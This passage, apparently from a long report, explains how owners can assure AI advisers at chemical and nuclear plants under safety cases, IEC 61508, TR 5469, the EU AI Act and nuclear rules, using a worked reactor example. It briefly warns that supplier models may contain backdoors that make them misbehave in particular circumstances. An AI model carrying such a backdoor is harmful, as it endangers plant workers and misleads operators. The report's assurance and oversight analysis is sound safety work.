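AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, such as the reactor's narrow model. That model has five possible answers, and a computer can compare them with the known causes. A language model writes free text, so a person has to read each test answer, including the parts that nobody expected.

Most owners also start from a language model that another company has trained. Adelard warns that owners may know little about where the model's data and code came from, and that it may contain backdoors that make it misbehave in particular circumstances. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers struggle to specify how any learned component works and to verify it. The developers of a general-purpose model also do not know where people will use it, so they cannot properly define its surroundings, hazards or safety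 requirements, and the plant owner has to do that work.

Restricting the language model to the same five causes would solve the marking problem and allow a computer to run thousands of test alarms. The owner would still not know what the model learned from, and the supplier could still change it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim in it is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 cooling failures". The evidence is something people can inspect, such as the results of 299 tests. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

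*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) says the argument should be deductive, so that if the supporting statements are true, the claim must be true. The test results show only that this version answered these 299 alarms correctly. To support the claim about future cooling failures, the owner must add that the test alarms were representative and independent, that the reviewers judged them correctly and that the plant will run the same version. The deductive form makes these assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them.

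Their later paper calls such an attack a defeater, meaning a claim that expresses a specific doubt. In the finished case, each defeater must be refuted or accepted as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look the same if the claim it supports were false. The owner learns almost nothing about runaways from a perfect score on routine alarms, because an adviser that never recognises a runaway would get the same score.

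### Adelard's three possible claims

Adelard doubts that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so it looks for claims about the wider system. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Broadly, the owner must reduce a risk further unless the cost or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Adelard suggests three ways to justify an AI component under ALARP, and an owner can use different ones for different hazards.

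A safety case can claim that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI. This argument works best when the AI's output is simple and a non-AI component limits it. If every permitted water flow were safe at every permitted feed, a bad choice within those limits would waste energy without endangering the vessel. But Adelard points out that a random number generator would also satisfy this claim. The owner must still show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative.

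The owner may instead claim that other components prevent the hazard. At the example reactor, these are the limiter, the trip and the relief device. The safety case then depends on how reliable these components are and whether the adviser can undermine them.

The remaining option is to claim that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. This might be true of a robot that spares workers a dose of radiation, provided that rescuing the robot when it breaks does not expose them to more. It is not true of the reactor's adviser, which in the layer of protection analysis causes ten times as many bursts as it prevents, even with the limiter. Lower energy bills do not count, because Adelard weighs risks against reductions in risk.

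### A short case for the reactor adviser

Suppose the owner uses the adviser only for energy advice during normal running, and the screen goes blank when the alarm sounds. The main claim is that the vessel will burst no more than 10 times in a million years.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bad advice starts at most 0.5 upsets a year | A trial of 1,000 recommendations, none of which started an upset |
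| The limiter stops nine in ten of these upsets | Test records; the limiter has its own flow sensor |
| Operators handle the alarm without the adviser, with a PFD of 0.1 | Drills with the screen blank |
| The trip and the relief device each have a PFD of 0.01, whatever the adviser does | Regular tests; drawings that show no connection to the adviser |
| The plant runs the version that was in the trial | Version records |

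If all five claims are true, the total is 6, as calculated earlier: 1 from cooling failures and 5 from bad advice.

The claim about 0.5 upsets a year is the weakest. At 95 per cent confidence, 1,000 recommendations without an upset show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, or three upsets a year. At that rate, bad advice could cause 30 bursts in a million years, bringing the total to 31. The owner would need about 3,300 recommendations without an upset to show, at the same confidence, that the total is no more than about 10.

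Even that record would leave a serious doubt, because the limiter lets bad advice through when scale has built up unnoticed in the cooling jacket. If one in ten harmful recommendations is of this kind, and there are 0.9 upsets a year, the total rises from 10 to about 18.

A better repair is to stop relying on the model's accuracy. The owner could set a rule that the adviser stays off for the rest of the year after its advice causes an upset, and could improve the trip's PFD to 0.005. Bad advice then starts at most one upset a year, however poor the model is. The total is 5.5, or 10 if one in ten harmful recommendations gets past the limiter because of scale. The claim depends on a switch that an inspector can check, but staff must still recognise when advice has caused an upset, and managers must keep the adviser off even when using it would save money.

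Even if the reactor meets the target, the owner must still show that the risk is ALARP. With the improved trip and no adviser, the reactor would have only 0.5 bursts in a million years. Leaving the adviser switched off would easily remove most of the risk, so to justify using it, the owner would have to show that giving up its benefits is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. An energy saving of a few per cent may not be enough to show this.

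### Can the architecture make up for an unproven model?

Bloomfield and Rushby write that the usual ways of checking AI, such as random testing, red-teaming and robustness checks, deliver "very low confidence". They compare correcting a model's dangers by training the same model further to a fox guarding the henhouse. They believe that moving from everyday reliability to the level a critical system needs takes different methods, not just more effort with the same ones.

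They still allow for AI in such systems. Much like Adelard, they conclude that engineers should put well-proven protection around any component they have little confidence in. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bloomfield has worked for Adelard. Ladkin, writing separately, treats how to enclose such software safely as an open problem.

The approach works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the study of 604 cases, the language models' first attempts passed the automatic check only 51 per cent of the time, but every case eventually passed after the system sent the errors back for correction. The check tested whether the output conformed to the modelling language, not whether it described the right system. Similarly, a limiter on water flow can easily check whether a requested flow is within set limits, but not whether it is the right flow for the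 situation.

Protection around an unproven model can be enough for energy advice at the reactor, because the model outputs one number and the trip acts on the temperature regardless of its cause. A language model that diagnoses alarms is much harder to guard against, because no simple device can check the diagnosis. The main defence in that case is the rule that the operator takes the protective step first.

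Surrounding protection also makes safety depend more on the hazard analysis, which is where Bloomfield and Rushby find that things go wrong in aviation. Someone has to foresee the scaled jacket before a limiter can be designed to allow for it. The protection also has to stay in place. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that the car's software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Volvo, the car's maker, had fitted an automatic braking system, but it had been disabled in favour of Uber's own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

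## Industrial safety standards and the EU AI Act

An owner with a sound safety case must still meet published standards and the law. The main general standard for industrial safety equipment is IEC 61508. The EU AI Act will add legal duties for some AI systems from December 2027. Both classify equipment largely by its role in safety, so they are hard to apply to an AI adviser that has no protective function but can still trigger a process upset.

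### The IEC 61508 life cycle

Chemical plants mostly apply IEC 61511, the process industries' version of IEC 61508. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, IEC 61508 itself is now used mainly to develop products, such as controllers and instruments, that plants then use under their own sector's standard.

The requirements follow the equipment from the first idea to its removal. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, gives the order of the work. For the trip at the example reactor, it would go roughly as follows:

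1. Engineers define what the plant includes, analyse its hazards and decide which safety functions it needs. One of them is to stop the feed at 180 °C.
2. They divide the functions between electronic equipment and other safeguards, and set a SIL for each electronic function. The relief device is mechanical, so it gets no SIL.
3. They specify the trip in detail, including how fast the valve must close and what it does if the power fails.
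4. Developers design and build the hardware under Part 2 of the standard and the software under Part 3.
5. Technicians install the trip and test the complete function.
6. The owner operates, maintains and repairs it, controls every change, and eventually takes it out of service.

Most of these requirements do not apply to an adviser that carries out no safety function. The hazard analysis must still include it, so an owner who adds an adviser to a running plant must return to step 1.

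The standard has little guidance on the operator's side of that analysis. According to a note in the draft, reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but the document does not cover the related human factors in detail.

### How assessors judge a SIL claim

Suppose the owner wants the improved trip, with a PFD of 0.005, to count as SIL 2. The assessor examines the whole chain from sensor to valve. The sensor has a PFD of 0.0015, the trip computer 0.0001 and the valve 0.0034. The trip fails if any one of them fails, so the assessor adds their PFDs. The total is 0.005, which is within the SIL 2 range.

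That calculation covers only random hardware failures. The standard also limits the SIL according to how many hardware faults the equipment can tolerate, and it requires each part to have enough systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 of confidence that its developers avoided or controlled design mistakes.

According to IEC (2025), engineers cannot generally calculate the probability of systematic failures. Under the standard's approach to systematic capability, they can still claim that a function meets its target if they have followed all the standard's requirements, which come from practical experience in industry. The claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a single safety system can never be lower than 0.00001.

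Good practice for training AI models is still unsettled, so an owner cannot apply the conventional methods to a trained model and assume they will provide the usual reliability.

Two kinds of check support the claim. A functional safety assessment judges whether the equipment achieves the safety it needs, and an audit checks whether people followed the planned procedures. Under the 2010 edition, one independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), has 98 pages on software alone.

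### What a certificate covers

The IEC publishes IEC 61508 but does no certification itself. Independent bodies such as the TÜV companies assess products against the standard, a process sometimes called safety certification, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

A certificate for the trip computer typically applies to a particular model and version, used as its safety manual prescribes. The certificate supports the trip's SIL claim but is not enough to establish it. In the example, the computer's PFD is low enough for SIL 3, but the computer contributes only 2 per cent of the trip's total PFD. If the valve had a PFD of 0.012, the total would be 0.0136 and the trip would drop to SIL 1, although the computer's certificate would still be valid.

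Some certificates cover how a company manages safety rather than a particular product. The CASS scheme, for example, publishes separate assessment templates for management and software. A supplier could hold a management certificate because it manages the development of its conventional controllers well, and also sell an AI adviser, so the buyer should ask whether the assessor examined the adviser.

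### AI in the 2010 edition

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. Part 3 lists it as a technique for correcting faults within a software design. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers may still use it at those levels, but they must justify the choice to the assessor.

Developers would have little precedent to follow. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that conventional safety standards recommend. The IET expects developers to fill this gap with alternative safety arguments, and warns that following its guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

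### Technology classes in TR 5469

ISO and IEC addressed this gap in 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives information and examples but sets no requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a product against it.

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways, one of which is a technology class based on how far engineers can justify the AI with known methods. The placements in the right-hand column are judgements, and assessors could reasonably disagree with them.

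| Class | How far known methods go | A possible adviser at the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards | A formula for the water flow, with a few coefficients that an engineer has checked |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction | A small model that picks the cause of an alarm from a list of five |
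| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | A language model that writes free text |

A model that learns from data can still be in class I. For example, a model might learn from plant records that the reactor needs 0.4 litres of water per minute for each litre of feed per hour. Engineers can extract that number, confirm it with a heat balance and put it in an ordinary program. TR 5469 allows the usual safety life cycle for knowledge that engineers have validated this way, but a large neural network may not contain such a number to extract.

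One product can also contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is class II or III. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe most of the code in a language-model adviser as class I, even though the network that writes the advice is not.

### Usage levels and the reactor adviser

The usage level depends on how directly the AI is involved in a safety function. Levels A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety system, B1 and B2 cover AI that developers use only to develop one, and C and D cover AI outside safety functions. An adviser can move between levels without any change to its model.

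| Level | Meaning | At the example reactor | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can lead to automatic decisions | The model closes the feed valve when it predicts a runaway | Taking away its power to act and leaving only diagnosis makes it A2 |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | The crew needs the adviser to interpret the 165 °C alarm, and the owner counts their response as a safety function | Displays and a procedure that work without the adviser make it C |
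| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip program | Letting it adjust the trip's settings in operation makes it A1 |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts the code for a diagnostic display | Using the model itself to diagnose alarms makes it A2 |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The adviser recommends water flows to save energy | If the crew comes to depend on it during alarms, it is A2 |
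| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Maintenance planners search old pump manuals | If the crew uses it while handling an alarm, it is C or A2 |

Energy advice fits level C well, because TR 5469's example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Without an adviser, the reactor's trip has to act 0.01 times a year, when the cooling fails and the operator does not handle the alarm. Bad advice that starts 0.5 upsets a year raises this rate to 0.51. With the limiter, the rate is 0.06, still six times the rate without an adviser.

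Bad advice can reach the plant through the operator even though the adviser runs on a separate computer. A supplier may cite that separation as a reason to prefer level D, but the case would be more convincing if every water flow the limiter permits were safe at every permitted feed, and the screen went blank during alarms.

Placing an adviser on this scale takes some interpretation. TR 5469 describes three steps for reducing risk: making the design inherently safe, adding protective devices and giving information to users. It provides methods only for protective devices, so they may not cover an adviser, which could be regarded as information for users. However, TR 5469 also gives an example close to an adviser, a simulation that shows a human supervisor the likely results of a decision, and places it at level C or D.

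The options under TR 5469 depend on both the level and the class. Existing safety principles are enough for AI of any class at level D, but TR 5469 offers no suitable set of methods for class III at any other level. A class III language model that gives energy advice at level C therefore has no recognised route to assurance, even though it does not control valves directly. The owner could use a simpler model, or strengthen the limits until a level D classification is credible. TR 5469 also restricts levels A to C to models that have finished learning before use, so a model that kept learning from the shift's decisions would have to be at level D.

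These results depend on some vague terms. Almost anything in a control room has some indirect effect on safety, so a strict assessor could put nearly every adviser at level C. TR 5469 acknowledges a similar difficulty with AI that diagnoses faults inside a safety system, where the evaluation can change with how much safety depends on the diagnosis.

### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring these classes into the standard itself. Its final voting stage closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still listed it as in development that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until the third edition is published, the 2010 edition remains current.

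The 2025 draft of Part 1, as BSI reproduces it, applies directly to class I software and, with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. It provides neither option for class III. According to a note, a safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A supplier could therefore advertise a language model on "SIL 3 hardware" without having shown anything about the model's answers.

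The drafts of Parts 1 and 3 did not fully agree. Part 3, which covers software, listed classes II and III together as within its scope, with a note referring to TR 5469 and TS 22440 (BSI reproduces this). The wording in Part 1 is easier to reconcile with TR 5469, which identifies no adequate methods for class III. IEC's summary of the final version of Part 1 mentions a clarification about AI but does not give the wording for each class. Waiting for the published text would be safer for anyone planning to rely on a class III route.

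Other changes could affect AI sooner. The summary of Part 3 in IEC's 2026 listing includes new requirements for offline software tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. A language model that drafts the trip program is an offline tool in the ordinary sense, so the tool requirements may matter even to engineers who would not put AI in the trip itself.

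TS 22440 is a multi-part technical specification that builds on TR 5469. According to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains the requirements and covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Experts from the international committees on AI and on functional safety are writing it together. Part 3 is a set of worked examples, and its latest recorded step is the end of comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). No part is recorded as published, so the class II route still lacks its requirements.

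### When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties according to the risk that an AI system poses. It also applies to non-EU suppliers that sell in the EU. The duties that matter most for industrial plants concern "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under product law or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses.

Under product law, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. These laws include the one on pressure equipment. A model that a supplier built into the device that protects the reactor vessel from excess pressure would probably be high-risk. An advisory system that the owner buys separately and runs on a control-room screen is not obviously a component of the vessel.

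Annex III lists the sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include chemical production, so the adviser at the example reactor falls outside this entry, however dangerous its advice may be. The same adviser could be covered at a plant that supplies heating to a town.

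### Whether an adviser is a safety component

The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Lawyers can read this definition broadly or narrowly when an AI system only gives advice.

On the broad reading, the word "or" means that a system can qualify because its malfunction endangers people, even if it has no safety function. An energy adviser at the town's heating plant would therefore qualify if its bad advice could overheat a boiler. The rest of the Act supports this reading. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that produce recommendations. Its article on human oversight also warns about over-reliance on high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which would make little sense if advisory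 systems could never be high-risk.

The narrow reading relies on the Act's recitals, which help to interpret it but do not create duties. They describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. An energy adviser does not provide this protection. The danger it poses is also arguably indirect, because an operator, a limiter and a trip stand between its mistake and any injury.

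Even under the narrow reading, some advisory systems can be safety components. The recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example, and a monitor may only inform an operator. Whether a system qualifies depends on the purpose of the information it provides.

| Tool at the town's heating plant | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Finds manuals for maintenance planners | Outside | Probably outside |
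| Recommends settings to save energy | Outside | Inside |
| Interprets safety alarms for the operator | Probably inside | Inside |

The broad reading fits the definition better than the narrow one but is a worse fit for the examples, and a court could well give weight to the word "directly". Paul, Weiss report that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. According to Cooley, the 2026 amendments also clarify the Act's scope, so a supplier should check any argument based on the 2024 definition against the amended text. A supplier of an alarm adviser for a power or heating control room would be unwise to assume that the system falls outside the Act.

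The supplier's intended purpose matters, but the owner can change it. An owner who puts a general-purpose language model to a high-risk use becomes its provider under the Act, with the provider's duties. Connecting an office chatbot to the alarm system could make the owner a provider.

### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Under Article 6(3), this can apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover safety components that become high-risk through product law, or any system that profiles people.

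A tool that sorts maintenance reports by date probably qualifies as procedural. A tool that groups 1,000 alarms an hour is harder to classify. Its task is narrow if it only puts alarms from the same pump side by side, but it influences what the operator does if it hides alarms it rates as unimportant.

Suppliers might also argue that if operators diagnose an alarm before seeing the adviser's output, as recommended, the adviser only improves a completed human activity. This argument seems weak when the operator has not yet acted, because the adviser is meant to change the decision if the diagnosis is wrong. A supplier that advertises better decisions in emergencies would also struggle to claim that its product does not materially influence them.

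A supplier that relies on an exemption has to document its assessment before putting the system on the market. A plant owner should ask for a copy, since it will describe how the supplier expects people to use the tool.

### Human oversight and self-assessment

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

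These duties cover information, skill and authority, three of the four conditions an operator needs to stop bad advice. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, so the owner of a plant with 15 minutes between alarm and trip still has to show that operators can exercise oversight within that time. Stopping an advisory system is also less useful than stopping a machine, because it does not undo advice the operator has already followed. The monitor's list of recently accepted recommendations would do more to help the operator reverse the output.

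Providers of high-risk systems have other duties, which include managing risk, controlling data quality, keeping records and ensuring adequate accuracy. For critical infrastructure under Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and no independent body is involved. The CE mark on an AI system that advises grid operators would therefore be the provider's own declaration, which is weaker evidence than a third-party assessment under IEC 61508. A SIL certificate does not prove compliance with the Act either. Gofore points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with EU law.

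### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. According to Cooley, the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

Under the new dates reported by Leaseurope, a trade association, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses that moved to December 2027. A grid operator that buys an alarm adviser in December 2026 would therefore have about a year before the duties begin. Contracts signed now should say who will produce the documents and who will pay for any redesign.

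### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, before the AI Act's high-risk duties. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems that the maker builds into a machine.

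At the example reactor, the motor-driven stirrer is machinery. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the stirrer when someone reaches into the open vessel would be a safety component. The adviser would not be one, because the Regulation's definition covers only components that have a safety function and whose failure would endanger people. The broad reading of the AI Act requires only that failure would endanger people.

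It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from data but no longer changes. One can argue that a frozen camera model does not evolve, and that its maker can test the version it sells. The opposing argument is that behaviour produced by machine learning remains hard to explain and verify after training stops. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the first argument, but a maker who relies on it risks an authority disagreeing and demanding the independent assessment.

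The Regulation adds design requirements for machines that evolve and have some autonomy. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and to keep that data for a year. The risk assessment must also cover behaviour the machine is meant to develop after sale.

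The 2026 amendments changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Makers of AI safety components for machines should therefore work from the amended versions of both laws, since advice written before July 2026 may be wrong about how the two relate.

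## Nuclear regulation

The EU AI Act leaves open whether a system that only gives advice can be a safety component. Nuclear regulators have more experience with this question because they have spent decades grading control-room equipment by its importance to safety. But they have few rules written for AI, so plant owners must fit each advisory AI system into grades designed for conventional instruments.

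### How nuclear rules grade equipment

US rules define equipment as "safety-related" if the plant relies on it, during or after accidents the plant is designed to withstand, to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit a serious release of radiation off the site. Some equipment outside this definition may still matter to safety.

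Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses three categories of safety function, which resemble those in the international nuclear standard IEC 61226. The class of each piece of equipment depends on the function's category and on how much the function relies on that equipment. The placements in the right-hand column are judgements.

| Category | Role in safety | An AI adviser that might belong there |
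|---|---|---|
| A | Principal | One that the crew needs for a manual action that prevents a serious accident |
| B | Significant contribution | One that the crew needs for a back-up to such an action |
| C | Any other contribution | One that groups alarms during an upset, where the crew can manage without it |
| None | No safety function | One that finds old maintenance reports for engineers |

An adviser's grade therefore depends on the crew actions assumed in the plant's safety analysis. In some accidents, operators must take an action that no automatic system performs. Under NRC guidance, the instruments that supply the main information for that action must meet the strictest requirements for accident monitoring. If operators could not take the action without an AI adviser, its owner would struggle to justify giving it a lower grade.

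### What an adviser must satisfy in each grade

Developers of safety-related equipment in the United States must follow a nuclear quality assurance programme, and the owner must be able to trace the design, tests and changes. The protection system must still work after any single failure, and faults in other equipment must not spread into it. Independent reviewers check the software at each stage of development.

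A plant owner can buy a part from a supplier that has no nuclear quality assurance programme, but must then identify the characteristics that matter for safety and verify them. This process, called commercial-grade dedication, works well for a pump because an engineer can measure its flow and pressure. For a language model, the critical characteristic would be something like identifying the correct cause of an alarm. The owner would have to verify this with hundreds of test alarms and repeat the tests after each update.

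An adviser that is not safety-related avoids most of these requirements, but the owner must still consider its effect on the plant. US rules let an owner make many changes without prior NRC approval. If a change affects the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report, the owner checks it against eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. The owner needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or make a new type of accident possible. Bad advice at the example chemical reactor raised demands on the trip from 0.01 to 0.51 a year, and an owner would find it hard to argue that a similar increase at a nuclear plant was minimal.

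The safety parameter display system is a useful precedent for an aid that is not safety-related. After operators misunderstood the state of the reactor during the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required plants to install this computer display, which gathers the most important readings in one place. In its 1982 requirements, the NRC did not insist on safety-grade equipment for the display, because the ordinary control-room instruments already had to give operators the information they needed. But owners had to isolate the display from the safety systems and train operators to handle accidents both with and without it.

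Regulators could reasonably require an AI adviser to meet the same conditions. Those conditions would probably not be enough, because a diagnosis is harder to check than a displayed pressure. The crew would therefore also need drills in which the adviser gives wrong advice.

### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

American rules specify much of what a nuclear plant owner must do, while British law mostly sets the result and leaves the owner to choose and justify the means. To add an AI adviser to a control room, an American owner would work through the eight criteria, whereas a British owner would grade the modification by its possible effect on safety and revise the safety case to show that the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable.

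ONR argues in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) that the British approach accommodates new technologies such as AI better than rules-based regimes, whose laws and standards often need time to catch up. ONR is judging its own system, and the difference is smaller than the term "rules-based" implies. The NRC's regulations are binding, but its regulatory guides only describe methods its staff accept, and an owner may propose others.

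British law gives the owner of an AI adviser more room to propose a design, but the owner knows less in advance about what ONR will accept. Where the law sets only goals, regulators often judge an owner's choices against established good practice. ONR acknowledges that good practice for AI in nuclear plants is still emerging and has not been validated by extensive use or regulatory scrutiny.

### US policy on digital common cause failure

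The NRC's commissioners adopted a policy on common cause failures in digital safety systems in 1993. In 2022, NRC staff proposed to broaden it in a paper numbered SECY-22-0076, and the commissioners approved an amended version in 2023. The policy now has four parts:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough defence in depth and diversity to cope with common cause failures in the digital system. The assessment must be more thorough for systems that matter more to risk.
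2. The applicant analyses each assumed failure using realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach or both. A risk-informed approach considers how likely an accident sequence is as well as its consequences.
3. The applicant shows that the plant can prevent or mitigate the failure, or that it adds little risk. If the failure is significant and other measures are inadequate, the plant needs a diverse way to do the job. This can be equipment that is not safety-related, if it is good enough, or a manual action, if there is time.
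4. The control room has displays and manual controls for critical safety functions that are unlikely to suffer the same failure. An applicant may propose something else if the plant is comparably safe.

The main change is the risk-informed option. Under the 1993 policy, an applicant needed a diverse backup for any assumed common cause failure that could disable a safety function, even if the accident requiring that function was very unlikely.

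Branch Technical Position 7-19 tells NRC staff how to review these assessments, using the kind of block-by-block analysis that Preckshot set out in 1994. The NRC added the broader policy in 2024. Since a 2021 revision, the depth of review has depended on the system's importance. A reactor trip system gets the full assessment. A simpler qualitative assessment can be enough for equipment that is not safety-related but directly changes reactor power. Equipment that does not directly change reactor power may need no assessment, provided its connections do not create a problem elsewhere.

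An AI adviser would probably fall into that last group, because it changes reactor power only through the operator. The word "direct" therefore matters as much here as in the EU AI Act, and relying on it has the same weakness. An owner should ask what happens if the adviser is wrong and the crew believes it, even if the formal grading does not require it.

The policy is stricter when the crew is the diverse backup for a failed digital trip system. An AI adviser that gets its data from that system could mislead the crew just when the plant depends on them. It also cannot replace the independent displays in part 4 unless its owner can show that the same failure is unlikely to affect it.

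Two ways of reducing the work are unlikely to help an adviser. The first is testing, which reviewers can accept as resolving the concern about a hidden software defect only if the device is simple enough to test every combination of inputs and internal states. A model that reads 42 signals, each at only ten levels, has 10⁴² input combinations. The second, the risk-informed option, requires a credible estimate of how often the adviser misleads the crew, which most plants do not have.

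### The NRC's gap analysis

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, examined more than 500 regulatory guides and then looked for conflicts in the regulations. For each guide, it asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave reviewers enough guidance to evaluate the result.

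The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The largest category covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides are written as if people do the work. Most regulations require an action without specifying who or what must complete it, which leaves room for AI. The exceptions include rules that call for physics-based methods to model emergency core cooling and how steel fractures.

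The institute judged the guides on developing, controlling and buying safety-related software adequate for AI as well as for other software, though they may need supplements. This seems optimistic for trained models, because a guide can apply to a model in principle and still require evidence that nobody can produce, such as a trace from each requirement to the code. The institute itself noted that machine learning raises questions about whether the data are sufficient and representative. It also wanted fail-safe designs to detect unfamiliar inputs and anomalous outputs, and to stop errors from spreading.

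The institute mostly raised questions about operator training, such as whether programmes would cover only the controls that people still use once AI takes over some tasks, or would need to cover sudden handovers from the AI to the crew. When the AI acts as an adviser, the second option is much safer, because operators need practice at diagnosis to judge its advice.

The analysis also considered digital advisers for radiation safety, which could track the rules, recommend actions and write reports. The guides imply that only certified professionals may perform some of these tasks. An owner might have a certified professional sign a report while the digital adviser generates its content, which would satisfy the wording of the guides but not necessarily their purpose.

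The institute recommended writing new guides on issues common to many uses of AI, rather than adding a paragraph about it to each of the 71 guides. Existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps, according to NRC slides from September 2025. The NRC set up a working group to follow up.

### The NRC's position in late 2026

The NRC held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. According to the NRC's notice (2026), the workshop covered the agency's own use of AI and regulatory and technical questions about AI in plants, and the organisers wanted feedback "to inform future regulatory approaches". In early November, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, and said that clarification or guidance may help in some areas. The accomplishments listed on its *Super Intelligence* page include the workshop and a strategic plan,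 but no new requirements for AI in plants.

That page has its title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The NRC uses the new term for the same technologies as before, so a plant that reports using "SI" may have only a document search tool.

More specific guidance may come from a trial safety evaluation of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked on it with NRC staff, and the team discussed a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda on the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page. The same page lists a 2025 talk by the AI company Nuclearn on how AI is changing 10 CFR 50.59 work. Using a model to help decide whether its own installation needs NRC approval would create a conflict of interest,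 so an engineer should make that assessment without it.

In September 2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight regulations, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Until the agency adopts final rules, owners have to follow the existing ones.

### The 2024 principles

In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to start from existing engineering principles and to consider how people and organisations will work with the AI. Developers should also design the surrounding system to manage the AI's failures, control the AI throughout its life and document the case for its safety and security.

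The regulators place each use of AI on a chart with two scales, the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. A tool that searches old reports and an advisory tool that diagnoses alarms both have low autonomy, but the consequences of failure are usually minor for the first and can be severe for the second. Using both scales prevents an owner from assuming that a tool is low risk because it only gives advice.

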